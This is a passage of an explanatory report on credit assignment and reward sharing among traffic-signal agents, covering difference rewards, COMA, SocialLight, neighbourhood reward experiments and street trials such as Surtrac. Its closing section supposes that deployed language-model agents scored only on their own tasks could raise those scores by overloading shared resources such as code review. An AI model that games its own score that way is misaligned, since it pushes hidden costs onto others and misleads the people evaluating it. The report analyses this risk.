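In another test, 50 agents chose among three overlapping routes between the same two points. Difference rewards again led to the best possible total, while local and global rewards fell short. The agents in these tests were all choosing a road or a section, so their default was to be absent, and the alternative could be calculated by subtraction alone. The result doesn't show that difference rewards work as well for signals, where the alternative has to come from a traffic model.

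Small errors in calculating the alternative can also matter. An earlier study reported a total of only about 8 for difference rewards on the beach. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that its formula removed the agent from only one of the two places where x appears. As printed, the formula equals about −0.18 times the local reward, so it gives the highest rewards in the sections that contribute least.

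### Learning the alternative with COMA

COMA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), doesn't need a simulator to replay each decision. During training, a central critic learns to estimate Q, the network's expected return for a given traffic state and joint action. The credit for signal i's action is

credit = Q(state, joint action) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(state, joint action with i's action replaced by a′)

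Here πᵢ(a′) is the probability that signal i would have chosen a′. The sum, called the counterfactual baseline, is the average return over all the actions signal i could have taken while the other signals' actions stay fixed. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as a difference reward computed with a learned critic rather than a model of the environment.

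Suppose the critic estimates a return of −30 if A releases the ten vehicles and −22 if it releases the eight. If A currently releases the ten 75% of the time, the baseline is 0.75 × (−30) + 0.25 × (−22) = −28. Releasing the ten gets a credit of −2 and releasing the eight gets +6, so training makes A more likely to release the eight. If a jam elsewhere lowered both estimates by 100, the credits would stay the same.

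Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias training, because the baseline doesn't depend on which action the signal took. The subtraction changes the credit of every action by the same amount, and since the action probabilities must add up to one, these changes cancel out on average.

The agents need the critic only during training, but the critic needs the traffic and actions at every intersection, which makes it hard to train for large road networks. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft and left the problem of large numbers of agents for future work. The credit also depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic hasn't yet learned that the ten vehicles will congest B, it will credit A for releasing them.

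*Local Advantage Actor-Critic for Robust Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) raises another objection, that COMA doesn't remove the noise from other agents' exploration. A gets credit for sending the ten vehicles if B happens to give them a green light, but gets blamed for the same choice if B tries a different phase the next time. Fixing B's action in the calculation doesn't help, because that action is partly random.

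COMA is still used for traffic signals. Rezaali and colleagues describe a 2024 controller by Song and others in which a central critic calculates this kind of credit for each intersection.

### Credit within a neighbourhood

SocialLight applies the same idea on a smaller scale. Each agent's critic covers only its own intersection and the adjacent ones, and it learns from the sum of their rewards, which are based on queue lengths. Five intersections with eight phases each have 32,768 joint actions. The critic takes the neighbours' actions as an input, so it estimates only eight values at a time, one for each phase the agent could choose.

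Using COMA's formula directly in each neighbourhood didn't work, and rewards failed to improve during training. Goel and colleagues suspect that the critic's early errors were to blame. They therefore replaced part of its estimate with the reward that actually followed:

credit = neighbourhood reward + γ × next baseline − current baseline

SocialLight then combines these credits over several decisions. This makes it depend less on an untrained critic but exposes it to more noise from the neighbours' actions.

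The table shows results from a simulated five-by-five grid, where Goel and colleagues compared three ways of training actor-critic agents:

| Training reward | Average trip | Delay per intersection | Average queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own intersection only | 395 s | 38 s | 1.71 |
| Sum over the neighbourhood | 386 s | 25 s | 1.11 |
| The same sum, with SocialLight's credit | 310 s | 10 s | 0.74 |

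Adding up the neighbours' rewards shortened queues by about a third but trips by only 2%. SocialLight's credit assignment shortened trips by a further 20%. The agents in the last two rows had the same inputs and network design, so this is good evidence that credit assignment limits what reward sharing can achieve. However, SocialLight's reward, like any that covers only a neighbourhood, does not directly penalise agents for harm two intersections away.

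In simulations of 196 signals in New York, SocialLight's average travel times were 35% and 27% shorter than max-pressure control's on two traffic patterns. VLALight's were 20% and 15% shorter on the same patterns. These results suggest that SocialLight, a 2023 method for assigning credit, is still competitive. They don't show which method is better, because the two experiments used different simulators, and VLALight worked from video and had no reinforcement learning on New York traffic.

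SocialLight has performed worse than some other methods on smaller networks. On one Jinan traffic pattern, it averaged 226 seconds, while CoordLight later averaged 199. This comparison is probably fair because max-pressure control had nearly the same result in both experiments. On one Hangzhou pattern, SocialLight was already slower than MPLight, at 301 seconds against 282.

### Sharing observations is different from sharing rewards

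Many of these methods give agents their neighbours' observations as well as their rewards. The two serve different purposes. If A can observe that B is congested but receives only its own reward, it still releases the ten vehicles, because 10 is more than 8. If A shares B's reward but can't observe B's queue, it has an incentive to avoid the harm but lacks the information to decide when to hold vehicles back.

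Suppose that when B has time to spare, the ten vehicles pass straight through it and leave the network, a network gain of ten. When B is congested, releasing them gains nothing. The average network gain per decision is then

| A's reward and information | B congested 10% of the time | B congested 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, observes B's queue | 9.8 | 9 |
| Shared reward, doesn't observe it | 9 | 8 |
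| Own reward, with or without observing it | 9 | 5 |

When B is rarely congested, a shared reward achieves nothing without the information. When B is often congested, the shared reward matters more.

VLALight's agents get traffic data from adjacent intersections and learn from both a local reward and a network reward. The local reward is the fall in the agent's own queue over one 30-second cycle. The network reward, which all the signals share, is the fall in the total queue over three cycles and has half the weight of the local one. On the busier New York pattern, the average wait was 880 seconds with both the neighbours' data and the network reward. It rose to 924 seconds without the network reward and to 1,114 without the neighbours' data.

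Information therefore mattered about five times as much as the shared reward in this test. But not all of the gain from information came from cooperation, because a camera covers only part of the approaching traffic, and data from upstream also helps an agent manage its own queue.

The test may also undervalue shared rewards, because VLALight assigns credit for the network reward imprecisely. In training, it tries six joint actions from the same traffic state and gives each one a network score, which every signal receives. All the signals can change their phases from one joint action to the next, so a signal may get credit for its neighbours' good choices. Removing this noisy reward probably reduces performance less than removing a precise one would.

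Yi and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison, because they tested ordinary Q-learning agents that exchange neither observations nor rewards, agents that exchange only observations, and their own method, which adds learned reward sharing. On the six-by-six grid, exchanging observations reduced the number of red lights per intersection from 0.90 to 0.78, and adding reward sharing reduced it to 0.58. In Shenzhen, the corresponding figures were 13.99, 2.02 and 1.71. The agents that exchange observations also use a different neural network from the Q-learning agents, which may account for part of the first reduction. Still, sharing rewards helped more on the grid and exchanging observations helped far more in Shenzhen, so VLALight's ratio is unlikely to hold everywhere.

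Sharing rewards can also leave a city with less to maintain than sharing observations. Rewards are used only during training, so agents with fixed sharing weights can run without any connection to their neighbours if their observations are local. Agents that rely on their neighbours' observations need a working data link at every decision.

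## Local against shared rewards in large networks

In a large network, the difficulty of assigning credit can outweigh the better incentives of shared rewards. The clearest evidence is the 196-signal experiment by Zijian Zhao and Sen Li in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, where learning collapsed when every signal was trained on the whole network's rewards.

### One network, four rewards

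Zhao and Li simulated a 28-by-7 grid modelled on Manhattan. The signals all ran copies of the same neural network. Every ten seconds, each chose a phase based on the current phase and the traffic on its incoming lanes. They learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far a policy can move in one update. The runs differed only in which signals' rewards counted towards the evaluation of each signal's actions.

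The table shows averages over three runs for the last fifth of training, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Rewards counted | Average queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Own intersection | 6.77 (0.04) | 298 s (47) |
| Own and adjacent intersections | 6.68 (0.21) | 276 s (58) |
| All within two links | 6.50 (0.06) | 259 s (45) |
| All 196 | 15.62 (0.23) | 969 s (49) |

With all 196 rewards, the network's total reward stayed close to its starting value throughout training. PPO's limit on policy changes almost never took effect, which suggests that the policy barely changed.

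Another experiment in the same paper failed for a different reason but ended with nearly the same figures. PPO weights each past decision by how much more likely the new policy is to make it than the old one. When Zhao and Li multiplied these ratios across all 196 signals, the product was too erratic to learn from, even though each agent counted only its own reward. The average queue was 15.63. A queue of about 15.6 is therefore probably what untrained signals produce on this network, and it doesn't measure how well signals would do if they learned a network-wide goal.

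### Bias against noise

To improve a policy, PPO estimates how the agent's action probabilities should change. Each reward in the estimate makes a separate contribution. If another signal's reward doesn't depend on the agent's action, its contribution averages out to zero, but it still adds noise to any finite sample. If the reward does depend on the action, leaving it out makes the estimate wrong on average, however much data the agent has. The two problems add up:

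expected squared error = bias² + variance

In the ten-vehicle example, leaving out B's reward makes signal A compare 10 with 8 instead of 0 with 8, so it chooses wrongly every time.

Suppose that every other reward A counts varies at random, with a standard deviation of five vehicles. To reduce the noise in the comparison to half the eight-vehicle gap, A needs about nine trials of each choice if it counts B and three other neighbours, and about 600 if it counts all 196 signals.

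Zhao and Li conclude that an agent should count exactly those intersections whose rewards depend on its action. They measured the error directly in a one-step game with 20 agents in a ring, where each agent affected the four on either side. The error was lowest when each agent counted rewards from about four agents on either side.

If an action barely affects a neighbour's reward, leaving that reward out can remove more noise than it adds bias. Zhao and Li suggest that future methods weigh the reduction in noise against the added bias. The best distance over which to share rewards also depends on the amount of data, because more experience per update reduces the noise but not the bias.

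### When all the harm falls on others

The same paper includes a game, the directed dilemma, in which local rewards fail completely. Twenty agents form a one-way ring. An agent gains from choosing a high-value action, but the action harms the next two agents and never the agent itself:

reward = value of own action − 3 × (nuisance from the two agents before it)

Agents that learned only from their own rewards all took the tempting action, and the team's return was −159. When they also counted the rewards of agents one step away, the return was +158. Repeated runs gave almost identical results.

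Counting the effect on agents one step away was enough to deter the harmful action, although the harm reaches agents two steps away. For example, suppose the action raises an agent's own reward by 2 and lowers the reward of each of the next two agents by 3. An agent that counts only the first of these losses has a net loss of 1, so it avoids the action. If the gain were 4, the agent would have to count both losses to avoid it.

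Counting all 20 agents also led to the good outcome. The noise problem is much smaller with 20 agents than with 196, and the rewards in this game had no added randomness.

Zhao and Li also tested three games in which agents bear part of the harm they cause. In one, neighbours who choose the same resource share its value, so crowding lowers an agent's own reward too. In these games, agents did best when they counted only their own rewards or those one step away. Counting rewards from farther away made little difference or slightly reduced the team's return.

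### What the Manhattan result depends on

Zhao and Li conclude that traffic is mostly like these last three games, because an intersection's own queue strongly reflects its own actions. But the local reward in the Manhattan experiment already included some information about the neighbours. Measured per lane, it was

reward = 3 × speed/15 − queue/50 − 0.3 × waiting time/1,000 − 1.5 × |traffic in − traffic out|/20

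The last term, pressure, penalizes one vehicle of difference between incoming and outgoing traffic almost four times as heavily as the queue term penalizes one queued vehicle. If we ignore speed and waiting time, signal A would release the eight vehicles out of the network whenever more than four were queueing at B, the same threshold as under MPLight's reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that signals rewarded only for short queues would do as well.

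The differences between the three local settings are also uncertain. Counting rewards within two links reduced the average wait by 39 seconds compared with own rewards, but with three runs each, a rough 95% confidence interval extends from an increase of about 65 seconds to a reduction of about 145 seconds. The 4% reduction in the average queue is more convincing because it is several times the variation between runs. When Zhao and Li repeated the runs with own rewards and with adjacent rewards, the gap in waiting time shrank from 22 to 15 seconds.

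Demand probably matters too, though the experiment didn't vary it. The local rewards kept queues at less than half the level under barely trained signals, so this network could still clear its traffic. In a network close to gridlock, a signal's choices can block intersections several links upstream, and neither its own queue nor its pressure reflects that harm.

### Independent learners on city networks

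Ault and Sharon (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control*, compared independent and coordinated learners on road networks and traffic patterns from Cologne and Ingolstadt. Until then, most researchers had tested their methods on networks of their own design. The benchmark, RESCO, includes two independent methods, IDQN and IPPO, which give each signal its own agent. IDQN uses deep Q-learning and IPPO uses PPO. The coordinated methods are MPLight, which uses pressure, and FMA2C, which extends MA2C's discounted neighbourhood rewards with managing agents that set goals for regions.

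The table shows the average delay in seconds in each method's best training episode:

| Network | IDQN | IPPO | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, 3 signals | 24 | 22 | 84 | 25 |
| Cologne, 8 signals | 22 | 21 | 60 | 33 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 signals | 31 | 31 | 48 | 49 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 signals | 60 | 68 | 78 | 90 |

In their best episodes, both independent methods beat both coordinated ones on all four networks. However, this measure overstates the performance of unstable methods. On the largest network, MPLight's delay later rose above 200 seconds, and IPPO also failed to converge. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN was the best method on every network except the one with eight signals.

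These results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the methods also differed in their observations and learning algorithms. For example, IDQN received more detailed traffic data than MPLight. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight performed poorly because it used one set of learned parameters for intersections with very different layouts.

FMA2C's delay was 44% lower than IDQN's on an artificial four-by-four grid of main streets and smaller avenues. Ault and Sharon warn against ranking the methods on this test, because the agents had different sensors. They also doubt that real networks pose such difficult coordination problems.

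### Later tests with crashes and blocked lanes

In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) retested the four methods on these networks and a regular four-by-four grid. They added incidents that blocked lanes and let drivers change route in response. In normal traffic, IDQN again did well. Its average travel time on the 21-signal network was 243 seconds, compared with 253 for FMA2C and 285 for MPLight.

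Even a simple local rule did well on some networks. Greedy control serves the phase with the most vehicles queueing or approaching and ignores the roads ahead. It was faster than max-pressure control on the grid, at 145 seconds compared with 160, and on the 8-signal and 21-signal networks. But on the three-signal road in Cologne, a fixed plan averaged 76 seconds and beat every adaptive method, including IDQN at 92 and greedy control at 135.

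Independent learning handled incidents poorly on the grid. When the researchers trained IDQN in normal traffic and then introduced incidents, its travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400. FMA2C's rose by only about 25 seconds, though it started from a much higher 217 seconds. But FMA2C wasn't always more robust. On the eight-signal network, its travel time almost tripled when incidents were introduced without further training, while IDQN's rose by 78%.

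In a later comparison, *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, the same researchers (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) found that IDQN was the fastest learned policy in three of five incident scenarios on a grid. In the most severe one, it averaged 573 seconds, compared with 277 for FMA2C and 233 for MPLight. The gap may partly reflect chance, since they tested only one trained model per method, or differences in training, since of the three, only MPLight's had trained with incidents. On the 21-signal network, where IDQN had also trained with incidents, it was again the fastest learned policy.

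### A shared objective with predicted effects

The 2026 paper also tests a planner, GNN-MPC, which beat all of these methods in every scenario. Each signal's plan minimises the same objective, predicted for the whole network, so no signal gains by passing congestion on. On the grid, the objective is the total queue. On the 21-signal network, it also includes waiting time and vehicles queueing further upstream.

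A neural network first learns to predict how queues across the road network respond to the signals' phases. Every ten seconds, the signals take turns choosing the sequence of phases with the lowest predicted cost, given the others' current plans. Each signal then applies only the first phase of its sequence and plans again.

When one signal compares its options, the other signals' plans stay fixed, so any queue that its choice doesn't affect is the same in every prediction and cancels out. This avoids the noise that made the shared reward useless in Manhattan. Difference rewards work the same way.

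On the 21-signal network, the average travel time was 233 seconds with the planner, 308 with IDQN and 310 with max-pressure control. The planner's advantage depended heavily on good predictions and measurements. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the neural network with a standard queueing model, travel time rose by 31%. Without data on queues further upstream, the planner did no better than max-pressure control.

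The planner also needs a lot of computation. On the grid, a decision took about ten seconds on average on a consumer graphics card, which is as long as the interval between decisions, and the slowest took 14.7 seconds. The simulation assumed that every plan was ready immediately.

### How influence fades with distance

If a signal has little effect on traffic far away, it loses little by ignoring distant rewards. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) prove a version of this for networks in which an agent's next state depends only on its own action, its current state and its neighbours' current states. In such a network, an effect can travel only one link per decision.

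Suppose something changes more than κ links away from an agent. The agent's rewards stay the same for the first κ + 1 decisions. Later rewards can change, but by then they count for less. If each reward is between zero and r̄, the change in the agent's expected return is at most

r̄γ^(κ+1) + r̄γ^(κ+2) + … = γ^(κ+1) × r̄/(1 − γ)

The largest possible return is r̄/(1 − γ), and distant changes can affect at most a fraction γ^(κ+1) of it. Qu and colleagues use this bound to design an actor-critic method in which each agent uses information only from within κ links. The method comes close to a point where small policy changes no longer improve the network's return, and the remaining error shrinks as κ grows. When κ is zero, the method is the same as independent learning.

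For traffic signals, this guarantee is very weak. With γ at 0.99, changes more than two links away could still affect 97% of the largest possible return. The two most distant signals on the Manhattan grid are 33 links apart, where the limit is still 72%. The theorem therefore can't explain why local rewards worked there.

Influence fades faster with distance if the effects of earlier traffic conditions wear off quickly. Qu and colleagues show that if the effect of the starting conditions on each agent shrinks by a factor μ per decision, the decay factor per link falls from γ to γμ. With μ at 0.5, the factor for changes more than two links away falls from 0.97 to 0.12.

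How quickly the effect of a disturbance fades depends on spare capacity. Suppose ten extra vehicles arrive at a signal that already receives 1,000 an hour. If the signal can serve 1,200 an hour, the extra queue clears in three minutes. If it can serve only 1,010, clearing takes an hour. In gridlock, the queue may never clear, so the condition for faster decay fails just when distant effects matter most. Qu and colleagues' traffic example also leaves out spillback. Vehicles can leave for a full link, but those that don't fit disappear from the model.

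Without discounting, effects that take a long time to arrive count as much as immediate ones, so influence doesn't automatically fade with distance. In a follow-up, *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020), Qu and others prove that influence still fades if interactions between agents meet an additional condition. They also found this fading in many randomly generated examples. An operator who cares about average travel time over the whole day is closer to the undiscounted case than to one where the next few minutes count most.

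The agents' policies also affect how far influence spreads. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) relates the rate of decay to these policies and lets each agent check, from local information, whether κ links are enough. Sharing observations can spread influence faster, because a signal may react to a neighbour's queue before those vehicles arrive. According to *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026), if agents act on what they observe one link away, the guaranteed decay per link weakens from γ to √γ.

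Small effects on many agents can also add up. If every agent had four neighbours and no two paths led to the same agent, there would be 4 agents one link away, 12 at two links and 36 at three. Because the number triples with each link, the effect on each agent would have to shrink by more than two thirds per link to keep the total bounded. On a street grid, the numbers grow much more slowly, so slower decay is enough. Even there, the total can matter, as when an extra vehicle in a crowded district slightly delays many others.

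The assumption that effects travel one link at a time can fail when drivers reroute. In the 2025 tests with incidents, drivers could learn about a blocked road from the radio, road signs or a phone and change route before they came near it. A queue at one signal can then change the traffic at another many links away within a single decision interval.

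## Decentralised signal control on real streets

Researchers can measure every road in a simulated network, but on real streets they usually measure only the intersections they change. The field trials described here include no documented case of a signal that improved its own traffic by congesting the next intersection. However, most could hardly have detected one, because they covered a single intersection or took no measurements beyond its exits.

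### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

The trial with the widest coverage took place at nine intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighbourhood in 2012. It tested Surtrac, which plans ahead instead of learning. Each signal groups approaching vehicles into queues and platoons, looks up to 120 seconds ahead, and chooses the order of service with the least total delay at its own intersection (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). It can revise this plan every second.

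Each signal also sends its neighbours a forecast of the vehicles it is about to release towards them, so they can prepare for a platoon before their own detectors register it. But the signal's objective still doesn't include delay at the next intersection. In the ten-vehicle example, signal B would receive a forecast of the ten vehicles, but signal A's objective would not reward holding them back.

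Smith, Barlow and colleagues acknowledge that any local strategy can make choices that look good locally but not globally, so they added a mechanism that changes phase early when spillback is likely. The mechanism matters at this site because the intersections are only 116 metres apart on average, which leaves room for about 15 cars per lane.

The pilot's evaluators drove the 12 busiest routes through the site with a GPS recorder, in March under the old timings and in June under Surtrac. Average travel time fell by 26% and waiting time by 41%. The longer routes crossed several of the nine intersections, so a queue that moved from one intersection to another would still have lengthened the measured trips.

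Some routes got worse even though the average improved. At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved on every measure, but only eight improved in each of the other three periods. Three of the four that got worse in the morning involved traffic on Penn Circle, and the researchers suspect that the old timing plan had favoured that road. Chance may also have contributed, since they usually drove each route only three times per period under each system. The old control was also a fairly weak baseline, because the signals were not coordinated outside rush hours and one intersection had a single fixed plan.

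The measurements came from a car, so they missed the effect on pedestrians and cyclists. According to an article reproduced by Carnegie Mellon University, pedestrians and cyclists noticed that they were waiting longer while cars idled less, because the system's cameras mainly tracked vehicles. Mobility Lab describes similar complaints from early in the deployment. Carnegie Mellon University later worked on an upgrade for all 50 intersections then in the system, partly to give pedestrians much more time to cross. This is the clearest harm in any of these trials, and it affected people at the signal's own intersection whose delay the system didn't count.

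### Max-pressure rules in the field

Three other trials used rules based on max-pressure control. All three replaced queue counts with travel times or delays, which are easier to measure, so none tested the original max-pressure rule.

In *Max-pressure traffic controller based on travel times*, Mercader, Uwayid and Haddad (2020) controlled one intersection on a main road in Jerusalem. They argue that travel time accounts for limited road space because it rises steeply as a link fills. According to Al Asif and colleagues, travel time was about 4% lower than under past fixed-time operation. Levin cautions that the results were limited and that the Bluetooth detectors missed vehicles without a Bluetooth device.

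Dixit, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *A simple crowdsourced delay-based traffic signal control*, tested a simpler rule at seven intersections in Thane and Noida in India and Bandung in Indonesia. They kept each signal's cycle length and order of phases. Every five minutes, they took delays from Google Maps and divided the green time in proportion:

green for a phase = available green × its delay ÷ sum of all the phases' delays

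For example, if three phases have delays of 60, 30 and 10 seconds and there are 100 seconds of green to divide, they get 60, 30 and 10 seconds of green. Unlike max-pressure control, this rule has no term for the roads ahead, so it doesn't discourage a signal from sending vehicles into a queue.

At each intersection, peak-hour delay fell by 12% to 30% on the approach that improved most. Delay rose on some minor approaches but fell by more on others at the same intersections. The comparison covered only delay on the roads leading into each intersection. UNSW's *More green lights to reduce congestion on roads* (2023) reports later experiments at 30 intersections, in which delays fell by up to 37%.

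Each test at the seven intersections lasted one to seven days, which gave drivers little time to change their routes. Route changes could matter where roads differ in width. The general version of the rule divides each delay by the road's saturation flow, whereas Smith's P0 policy multiplies the two. In Smith's network, the narrow road has half the saturation flow of the wide one and, once drivers have settled on their routes, a longer delay. The rule would therefore give the narrow road more than two thirds of the green, limiting the network to 1.33 vehicles a second, compared with two under P0. The problem didn't arise in the trials because most approaches had similar saturation flows.

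*An experimental study on Max-Pressure traffic controller based on travel time delays* (Zoabi and Haddad, 2025), the most recent of the three trials, tested a controller at a T-intersection that was isolated from its neighbours for the experiment. The controller performed better than the existing actuated one. The isolation made the comparison cleaner, but it also means the result provides little evidence about effects on other intersections.

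### How SCOOT and SCATS limit overloading

Centrally coordinated systems such as SCOOT and SCATS leave individual signals with less control over their own timings. They collect detector data from across a network and send updated timings back to the local controllers.

SCOOT's detectors are usually at the start of each link, just past the previous intersection. The system uses their counts to predict when vehicles will reach the next stop line. It then makes small, frequent changes to the green times, the cycle length that neighbouring signals share, and the offset (the time between the start of green at one signal and at the next). When it adjusts an offset, it estimates stops and delay on the links on both sides of the intersection, so it partly accounts for harm to traffic at the next signal.

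SCOOT and SCATS divide green time more locally. SCOOT is designed mainly to keep the busiest approach from getting too close to capacity, while SCATS balances how fully the competing approaches use their green. Both resemble Webster's method, and neither routinely subtracts the downstream queue.

Other features protect against overloading. If vehicles are standing on one of SCOOT's upstream detectors, the link is nearly full, and the system can give it more green. Engineers can also protect a sensitive link by gating, which makes the queue form further upstream, where there is more room. SCATS groups intersections around a critical one, gives each group a common cycle length, and links neighbouring groups when traffic makes this worthwhile. Its detectors are usually at the stop line, so it has less direct information about how far back a queue reaches.

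Gating depends on engineers choosing the right links to protect. Al Asif and colleagues note that central coordination needs more communication and computing as the network grows, and that a central failure can disrupt coordination over a large area.

### Learned signals in Salford and Cambridge

The British company VivaCity has tested a reinforcement-learning controller on public roads. UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023) describes a comparison of the controller with SCOOT in Salford, next to Manchester, in June and July 2022. VivaCity trained the controller in a traffic simulation. On the street, the controller used data from roadside cameras and evaluated its options every 0.6 seconds.

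UKTIN describes the goal in general terms, as reducing congestion and waiting for several kinds of road user. Connecting Cambridgeshire's report on a trial of the same system in Cambridge says that the system makes short-term decisions from current vehicle positions and will optimise whole regions in the future. The controller therefore probably gave little weight to effects on distant intersections.

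At two Salford intersections 150 metres apart, journey times were 13% lower than under SCOOT. At a pair of pedestrian crossings, journey times were 5% lower on a Friday, when the cameras used 4G, and 6% lower on a Wednesday, when they used 5G.

The 5G result is surprising because the cameras had an acceptable connection only 61% of the time that week, compared with at least 95% at the other two intersections, which used 4G. Whenever a camera lost its connection, the controller filled in a fail-safe value and in effect couldn't detect vehicles or pedestrians there. The gain was no smaller under these conditions, which suggests that ordinary differences between days explain part of the results. UKTIN also warns that the comparison between 4G and 5G includes only a small number of journeys.

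In Cambridge, the learned system performed about as well for motor traffic as MOVA, an established British controller for individual junctions, after engineers had recalibrated it. One of the two Cambridge test sites used MOVA, and Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot* (2021) lists that site as "independent of other junctions". If the comparison took place there, as seems likely, there was no nearby junction where the learned system could have made traffic worse.

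A newer system in San Anselmo, California, has controlled one busy intersection since August 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) describes the system as AI-based but does not describe it as learned. The system simulates traffic up to ten times a second and selects the best of the permitted timings. Time spent in traffic fell by about 30%, but this figure covers only that intersection.

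### How a narrow evaluation hides a displaced queue

Suppose 1,200 vehicles want to pass signal A and then signal B during a peak hour, and B can serve only 1,000. A new controller at A raises the number of vehicles it releases from 1,000 to 1,100:

| | Old control | New control |
|---|---|---|
| Queue at A after one hour | 200 vehicles | 100 vehicles |
| Queue at B after one hour | 0 | 100 vehicles |
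| Waiting at A during the hour | 100 vehicle-hours | 50 vehicle-hours |
| Waiting at B during the hour | 0 | 50 vehicle-hours |
| Vehicles that get past B | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An evaluation confined to A would show that waiting had halved, even though nobody gets past B any sooner. If the queue at B also adds a minute to the trips of 300 drivers who are going elsewhere, the network loses five vehicle-hours.

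The spacing of the intersections affects whether A could detect the problem from its own measurements. B's queue grows by 100 vehicles an hour, so it would fill a single lane of average length at the Pittsburgh site in about nine minutes and then block A. A longer link could hold the whole queue until the peak ended.

In Salford, VivaCity measured journey times by matching number plates between cameras upstream of the usual queues and cameras just past the exits. For the two intersections 150 metres apart, the measurements covered the link between them, so they would have included a queue that moved from one to the other. They would have missed a queue at the next intersection unless it reached back to the exit camera, and any waiting upstream of the first camera if a queue grew beyond its usual length.

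The comparison with SCOOT is also complicated because some of the delay at an intersection under SCOOT may reduce congestion at a busier one downstream. A controller that removes this delay will improve journey times at the intersection it controls, whether or not the whole network benefits.

Such errors can affect investment decisions. UKTIN estimates that cutting journey times by 1% at a single junction saves road users £45,000 a year. This calculation still counts the time as saved if road users lose it again in a queue at an unmeasured junction.

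Measuring only intersection A can also miss benefits. If the queue at A becomes short enough that it no longer blocks the intersection upstream, drivers there save time that A's measurements don't include.

A better evaluation would count vehicles entering and leaving a larger area that includes the next intersections in every direction. These counts give the total time vehicles spend there. Alternating the old and new control weekly, as Lucerne did, would avoid comparing different seasons. Where signals already use delays from Google Maps, engineers could collect the same data for neighbouring intersections without installing more detectors.

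### Few deployments and strict limits

Learned signals have also had few opportunities to cause this kind of harm. *Traffic-R1* (2025) describes field deployment as rare, partly because policies trained for one city work poorly in another and their decisions are hard to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* adds that many studies use simplified signal timings and don't sufficiently test how trained signals handle changes in demand.

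Hardware is an obstacle even for hand-written rules. Levin notes that most existing signal controllers cannot run max-pressure control and may need expensive replacements. Minnesota Transportation Research's *Refining Max Pressure Traffic Signal Control to Improve Traffic Flow* (2025) reports that max-pressure control now works on Hennepin County's signal hardware and that a street test is the next step.

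Deployed systems also operate within limits that many simulated agents don't have. In Pittsburgh, the existing signal controllers still enforced minimum and maximum green times, and Surtrac could fall back on default phase lengths if sensors or connections failed for a long period. The green-time limits rule out extreme policies, such as keeping a main road green almost all the time, as the left signal did in Zhang, Yang and Zha's simulation.

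Minimum and maximum green times don't prevent a signal from overloading its neighbour. Suppose a signal with a 90-second cycle must give traffic heading to a neighbouring junction, B, between 20 and 50 seconds of green. At a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, it can release anywhere from 400 to 1,000 vehicles an hour. If B can serve only 600 an hour, the signal can overload it without breaking either limit.

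## Dividing one objective among many deployed AI agents

In street trials, measurements at a single intersection can make a controller look better than it is. An organisation that runs many AI agents could overrate them in the same way if it checks only whether each agent finishes its own task. An agent here is a language model that chooses its own next steps and acts through software, for example by editing code or calling online services.

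Language models can also control traffic. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrafficClaw*, trained one to manage signals, motorways, buses and taxis in a SUMO simulation of New York. Its reward covers the whole system:

reward = throughput − average travel time + improvement over a standard method + coordination score

Another language model supplies the coordination score by judging whether the actions for different services conflict. The table shows the average travel time of all vehicles in Manhattan, in seconds, for three pairs of services:

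| Services | Managed separately | Managed together, no coordination score | Managed together, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses and signals | 466.0 | 461.1 | 459.9 |
| Motorway speed limits and signals | 459.7 | 463.4 | 451.9 |
| Motorway speed limits and ramp signals | 505.0 | 506.1 | 504.6 |

The full reward shortened trips by 1.3%, 1.7% and 0.1% in the three cases compared with separate management. Without the coordination score, trips took longer under joint management than under separate management in two of the three cases. The gains are so small that chance may explain part of them.

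TrafficClaw doesn't have to divide credit between agents, because one model makes all the decisions. Large organisations often can't work this way. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* that a central agent collecting requests from thousands of developers would become a bottleneck.

### The argument and the objections to it

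The argument that the traffic problem carries over to such organisations has three premises. The agents share a resource they can overload, each agent's score leaves out the load it places on others, and optimising the scores leads agents to raise them by adding to that load.

Software review is a well-documented example of a shared resource. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone normally reviews before it is merged into the code base. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites data from Faros AI, which sells developer analytics. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Other changes between those periods may have contributed.

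Unlike road space, review capacity can grow quickly if AI does the reviewing. However, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers, and the results did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling so many changes. Only 1% of respondents had no experience with AI review, so the survey mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Automation can still create spare capacity, and the agents then do little harm to each other until demand catches up.

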